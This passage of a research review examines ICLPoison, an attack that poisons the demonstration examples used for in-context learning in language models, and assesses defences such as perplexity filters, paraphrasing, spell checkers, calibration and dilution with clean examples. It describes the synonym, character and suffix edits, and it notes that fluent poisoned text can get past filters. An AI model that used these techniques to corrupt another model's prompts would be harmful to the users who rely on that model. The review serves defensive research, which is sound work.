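The transfer results suggest that choosing edits by hidden states helps the attack. Synonym edits made with Llama2-7B and those made with the victim's own model are the same kind of edit and have the same budget, but only the second set is fitted to the victim's hidden states. On SST-2, the fitted edits lowered accuracy by 9 to 21 points more than the Llama2-7B edits did. It is unknown how much of the remaining damage random edits would have caused.

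Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They changed the sentiment of SST-2 examples, usually by adding a negation, and updated the labels to match. One altered example reads "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". Each prompt had 32 examples and repeated an instruction to answer only "positive" or "negative". The software also blocked any other answer.

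Llama-2-7B got 100.0% right with 32 ordinary examples and 56.9% with 32 examples altered by negation, even though every label was correct. (The paper's main text gives the starting accuracy as 96.4%, but the detailed results show that this was the score with no examples.) When Qiu and colleagues instead replaced every input with an irrelevant fact, such as a statement about the sun rising, accuracy fell only to 85.6%. The negations reduced accuracy about three times as much, though they left most of each sentence intact.

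The choice of edit can therefore matter far more than its size, so ICLPoison's edits plausibly do much more harm than random ones would. But the same experiment suggests that some of the harm may come from a mismatch between the examples and the queries. When Qiu and colleagues altered the test queries in the same way as the examples, Llama-2-7B did better with altered examples (88.7%) than with ordinary ones (48.0%). The model had apparently learned something from the altered examples that didn't suit ordinary queries. ICLPoison also combines altered examples with ordinary queries, so this mismatch could explain part of its effect. Testing it on similarly edited queries would help to show how much.

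### Newer models

All the models ICLPoison attacked date from 2023 or earlier, and there are signs that the best recent models would resist it better. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, with 31 and 27 billion weights, still scored 99.9% and 99.4% when all 32 examples were altered. Smaller models from the same families lost more accuracy, with the two-billion-weight Gemma-4, for instance, falling from 99.8% to 83.2%. Larger models didn't always lose less, since Llama-2-70B lost 12 points and Llama-2-13B only 3.

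Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test closer to ICLPoison, which leaves labels unchanged. They added irrelevant numbers to the example math word problems without changing the answers. On the harder problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger Llama-2 models did not lose accuracy.

These results don't show that ICLPoison would fail on a current model. The negations and extra numbers weren't optimized to do the most harm, and 32 examples give a model more information than five. With half the examples altered, Llama-2-7B still scored 95.0% in the sentiment test, whereas ICLPoison's synonym edits at a 50% poisoning rate cut the model's accuracy to 46.3%. The instruction and the restriction to valid labels probably also helped the model.

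A rerun of ICLPoison on newer models would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest follow-up, *From Theory to Practice* (Jhuma and Faisal, 2025), applies random synonym swaps and negations to tweets about a respiratory virus. It lists Zephyr-7B as the model, but a placeholder function simulated the predictions. Accuracy was 33.4% with clean examples and 36.9% with poisoned ones, both close to chance for three labels, so the study doesn't show whether the attack works.

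## Defences and how well they worked

ICLPoison leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a defender must work on the examples or the prompt. Zhao and colleagues warn that traditional defences may struggle for this reason. Their warning applies to methods that retrain or repair a model, but methods that filter or rewrite text can also work on an example pool.

He and colleagues tested several of these defences with Llama2-7B and a fully poisoned pool. In every test, the attacker computed the edits beforehand without trying to evade the defence, so the defences would probably do worse against an attacker who did.

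### Perplexity filtering

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the score is the average negative log-likelihood per token:

```
score = −(1/n) × [log p(t_1) + log p(t_2 | t_1) + … + log p(t_n | t_1, …, t_(n−1))]
```

He and colleagues use "perplexity" to mean the average negative log-likelihood per token, though strictly it is the exponential of that average. A higher score means more unusual text. On SST-2, the average score under Llama2-7B was 5.48 for clean examples, 6.66 for those with synonym edits, 7.45 for those with character edits and 7.75 for those with added suffixes.

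A working filter needs a threshold above which it rejects an example. He et al. did not set one, so they don't report how many poisoned examples a filter would catch or how many clean ones it would reject.

Their figures do allow a rough estimate. Beside each average they print a margin, such as 1.16 for clean SST-2 examples, and call it a standard error. That is far too large for the standard error of an average over a whole dataset, so it is probably the standard deviation of the individual scores. If so, and if the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of clean examples would catch about these percentages of the poisoned ones:

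| Dataset | Synonym | Character | Suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 16 | 54 | 63 |
| CoLA | 12 | 86 | over 99 |
| Poem | 23 | over 99 | 99 |
| Emo | 9 | 77 | 79 |
| AG News | 60 | 94 | 97 |

These estimates suggest that a filter would be quite useful against suffixes and character edits but would miss most synonym edits, except on AG News. Small rises may be easier to see there because the scores of long texts vary less. Detection also depends on the choice of model. With Pythia-6.9B, synonym edits raised the average SST-2 score only from 5.56 to 5.58, so a filter could hardly detect them.

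An attacker could also add a perplexity limit to the search, and results from other attacks suggest that fluent poisoned text gets past filters. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a filter that flags high perplexity caught few poisoned fine-tuning inputs because their median perplexity was lower than that of the clean inputs on all three tasks. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of the filters, which included anomaly detection and a language model acting as judge, found none of the 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Both attacks target training data, and their poisoned texts read more naturally than ICLPoison's do.

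ONION, an older defence, applies the same idea word by word, deleting words that make a text much less probable. Zhou and colleagues tried it against their suffix attack, which pushes every answer towards "positive". It restored between 0 and 78% of the accuracy lost on negative reviews, depending on the model and dataset, and none on LLaMA3.1-8B, the newest model they tested. Nobody appears to have tried ONION on ICLPoison's suffixes, which look much more like gibberish and might be easier to remove.

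### Paraphrasing

Here the defender asks another language model to rewrite each example before using it. He and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite the examples and Llama2-7B to do the task. Each cell shows Llama2-7B's accuracy before and after the rewriting, in percent:

| Dataset | Clean | Synonym | Character | Suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 88.6 → 83.1 | 18.5 → 52.1 | 26.8 → 60.2 | 20.4 → 80.2 |
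| CoLA | 63.8 → 65.2 | 15.3 → 36.5 | 22.7 → 50.6 | 13.6 → 58.5 |
| Poem | 62.9 → 63.7 | 18.1 → 34.3 | 23.3 → 43.7 | 17.2 → 55.2 |
| Emo | 73.1 → 75.5 | 14.9 → 40.7 | 17.5 → 48.3 | 12.7 → 66.8 |
| AG News | 73.2 → 70.6 | 13.6 → 38.2 | 19.4 → 47.2 | 11.9 → 64.3 |

Paraphrasing nearly cancels the suffix attack. Averaged over the five datasets, it closes 88% of the gap between the poisoned score and the score with paraphrased clean examples, compared with 56% for character edits and 44% for synonym edits. He and colleagues write that paraphrasing "largely retains" the effect of the synonym edits. This slightly understates how well the defence works, although the score on SST-2 after paraphrasing is still close to chance, at 52.1%.

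The printed samples suggest why the results differ. One news item about bombings in Madrid ends in the suffix "Gould}}$,attempt". GPT-4 left the suffix out when it rewrote the item, since a meaningless string has no content for a paraphrase to preserve. But in the synonym sample about oil prices, GPT-4 kept both "coarse oil" and "unified states", treating the wrong words as part of the text's intended meaning. He and colleagues say synonym edits survive because they preserve the meaning of the text, but the edits in this sample survived even though they changed the meaning.

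ICLPoison includes no examples of paraphrased character edits. Paraphrasing may have had middling results against these edits because GPT-4 can repair a misspelling like "Federgr" from context but has to guess at a badly damaged phrase.

Paraphrasing clean examples lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on SST-2 and 2.6 on AG News, and raised it slightly on the other three datasets. The method seems odd for CoLA, though, because CoLA's labels mark whether a sentence is grammatical. A paraphraser will tend to fix the ungrammatical sentences, which makes their labels wrong.

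Someone who can pay for GPT-4 to paraphrase the examples might simply give it the task instead. GPT-4 scored between 81.5 and 86.1% on SST-2 when it used the poisoned examples directly, about as well as Llama2-7B did after GPT-4 had cleaned up the easiest of the three attacks. Paraphrasing makes more sense when the example pool is small and there are many queries, because the user rewrites each example only once.

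### Grammar and typo checkers

He and colleagues also ran Grammarly and Microsoft Editor on the SST-2 examples and counted errors as a share of all words:

| Check | Clean | Synonym | Character | Suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammarly, correctness errors | 4.89 | 5.04 | 10.31 | 11.97 |
| Microsoft Editor, spelling errors | 2.72 | 2.68 | 7.25 | 10.08 |
| Microsoft Editor, grammar errors | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

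He and colleagues conclude that the attack can bypass grammar and spelling checkers, especially with synonyms. This is right for synonyms, which hardly change the error rates. But the other two kinds of edit more than double Grammarly's error count and roughly triple or quadruple the spelling errors, so a user who compared a new batch of examples with older, trusted ones would have good reason to be suspicious. Identifying individual poisoned examples would be harder, since clean reviews contain errors too, and the researchers did not try it.

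Automatic typo correction helped less than one might expect. After correction, accuracy was 90.2% with clean examples, but only 23.7% with examples poisoned by synonym replacement, 35.8% with altered characters and 41.4% with added suffixes. Strangely, a tool built to fix misspellings worked better against suffixes than against altered characters, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Calibration and similar examples

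Contextual calibration corrects a model's bias towards one label. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the user replaces the query with an empty one such as "N/A" and records the probability the model gives each label. If the model gives "positive" 70% and "negative" 30% for "N/A", and 60% and 40% for a real query, the user divides each of the real query's figures by its "N/A" counterpart and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This gives 39% and 61%, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative".

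Calibration applies the same correction to every query. It can undo a general lean towards one label, but if the poisoned prompt has stopped the model from telling good reviews from bad ones, a fixed correction can't restore that ability. This is consistent with the SST-2 test, where accuracy with synonym edits was 19.2% after calibration.

Selecting examples by similarity left accuracy at 17.4%. It could hardly have helped, because every example in the pool was poisoned. The paper does not establish whether similarity selection helps when only part of the pool is poisoned.

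Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, found that selecting examples by similarity made attacks on the examples 2% more successful overall. The results for LLaMA-2-7B were more mixed. Under advICL, the earlier attack that edits the text of examples, ordinary ICL lost 34% of its accuracy on SST-2, while three similarity methods lost 26 to 28%. On RTE, ordinary ICL lost less, at 14% compared with 19 to 28% for the similarity methods.

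Yu and colleagues also propose a defence, DARD, which adds attacked texts to the pool of examples so that the model sees some in its prompt. It lowered attack success by 15% compared with their baselines. DARD would be hard to use against ICLPoison, where attacked texts already in the pool cause the harm.

Other recent work protects ICL from altered queries. *ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies an attack that adds a claim such as "This is a benign text!" to a toxic message. Putting adversarial examples in the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 62.2% to 4.6%. The example pool was clean, so the result is little evidence of how well this defence would work against poisoned examples.

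### Diluting the poison with clean examples

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, present what they call the first defence against backdoors planted in a prompt's examples. They suppose that a model reading such a prompt learns two concepts at once, the real task and the backdoor rule, and mixes them:

```
P(answer) = w_task × P(answer | task) + w_backdoor × P(answer | backdoor)

R = w_task / w_backdoor
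attack success ≤ 1 / (1 + R)
```

Each clean example raises R, because the task explains the example's label at least as well as the backdoor rule does. If R starts at 1/4, the limit on attack success is 80%. If each clean example then doubled R (a rate invented for illustration), four of them would raise it to 4 and lower the limit to 20%. The derivation assumes that the two weights vary independently, which is hard to reconcile with a mixture of two concepts whose weights sum to one, so the formula is better treated as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

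ICLShield adds clean examples to the suspect prompt. Half are the examples whose embeddings (vectors that represent their content) are most similar to the prompt's, on the assumption that they resemble the hidden trigger. The other half are those whose correct label the model predicts most confidently when given the prompt. Adding six examples gave a good balance between protection and prompt length.

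Ren and colleagues report that the defence lowered attack success by an average of 29 points across the open models and tasks, compared with about 3 each for ONION and for translating the text into another language and back. For Llama2-7B on SST-2, it lowered attack success from 93.3% to 33.1% without reducing accuracy on clean inputs. But on AG News, it cut GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy on clean inputs from 69.1% to 51.9%. With OPT-66B on SST-2, it cut that accuracy from 87.6% to 68.6%, and the backdoor still worked 76% of the time.

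On GPT-Neo-1.3B, ICLShield reduced attack success from 92.2% to 36.0%. Most of that reduction came from the clean examples themselves rather than from ICLShield's rules for selecting them, since randomly chosen clean examples did only about 9 percentage points worse.

Ren and colleagues tested ICLShield only on ICLAttack and BadChain, both of which need a trigger. Its rules may not suit ICLPoison, whose prompts contain no trigger that the similarity rule could detect. The confidence rule also relies on the model doing the task well without a trigger, which ICLPoison prevents. Plain dilution with clean examples might still help, since Llama2-7B did much better when half the pool was clean.

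Zhou and colleagues ran the closest test on an attack without a trigger. They added a few clean examples (two, in the case they mention) to prompts whose other examples carried adversarial suffixes. The clean examples restored 40 to 86% of the accuracy lost on negative reviews when placed before the poisoned ones, and 0 to 63% when placed after them.

But someone who has clean examples could leave the poisoned ones out, and Zhou and colleagues' results support this. With only two clean examples, LLaMA3.1-8B averaged 90.4% over positive and negative SST-2 reviews, compared with 70.4% when the clean examples came before poisoned ones. The other three models also did better on SST-2 with only the clean pair. Dilution is worth considering mainly when the user can't tell which examples are poisoned.

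### The spectral filter

Jhuma and Faisal propose removing poisoned examples with a statistical filter. It converts each text into a vector, finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, and discards the 2% of texts that lie furthest along it. This can work if poisoned texts form a small, distinct group.

Because the study used a placeholder function instead of a model, it gives no evidence that the filter works on ICL. The filter flagged 874 of 50,285 tweets whether 25% or 100% of them were poisoned, and accuracy afterwards was 46.67% every time. When all the tweets were poisoned, more than 49,000 remained after filtering, so the filter can't have kept accuracy steady. The study also counted every flagged tweet as poisoned when calculating detection rates, so those rates don't account for false alarms.

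### What a user can do

Paraphrasing was the only defence tested on ICLPoison that led to a large recovery in performance, and it did so reliably only against suffixes, which a careful reader could spot without it. Synonym edits remain the hardest to remove.

Recording where each example came from is sensible because it lets users refuse or delete everything from a doubtful source, although no experiment has measured how much this helps. For a task that needs only five examples per prompt, writing a few dozen by hand may be easier than checking thousands from strangers.

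Testing the model on a small set of trusted queries with known answers would also help detect the attack. ICLPoison lowers accuracy on the whole task, so it is much easier to notice than a backdoor. Even with only a tenth of the pool poisoned, synonym edits lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 by 13 points. If the user draws new examples for each query, 100 queries give a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to reveal most 13-point drops. Repeating the test separately for each source of examples could show which source to drop. This follows from the published accuracies, but nobody has tried it as a defence.

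Voting is another untested defence. The model would answer each query several times with different examples, and the most common answer would be used. This is the ICL counterpart of shard-and-aggregate defences, which divide the training data into parts and combine the results. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports that those defences cut the success of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. At a 10% poisoning rate, most five-example prompts contain no poison, so the clean prompts would often outvote the poisoned ones. In a heavily poisoned pool, where most prompts give wrong answers, voting could make the results worse.
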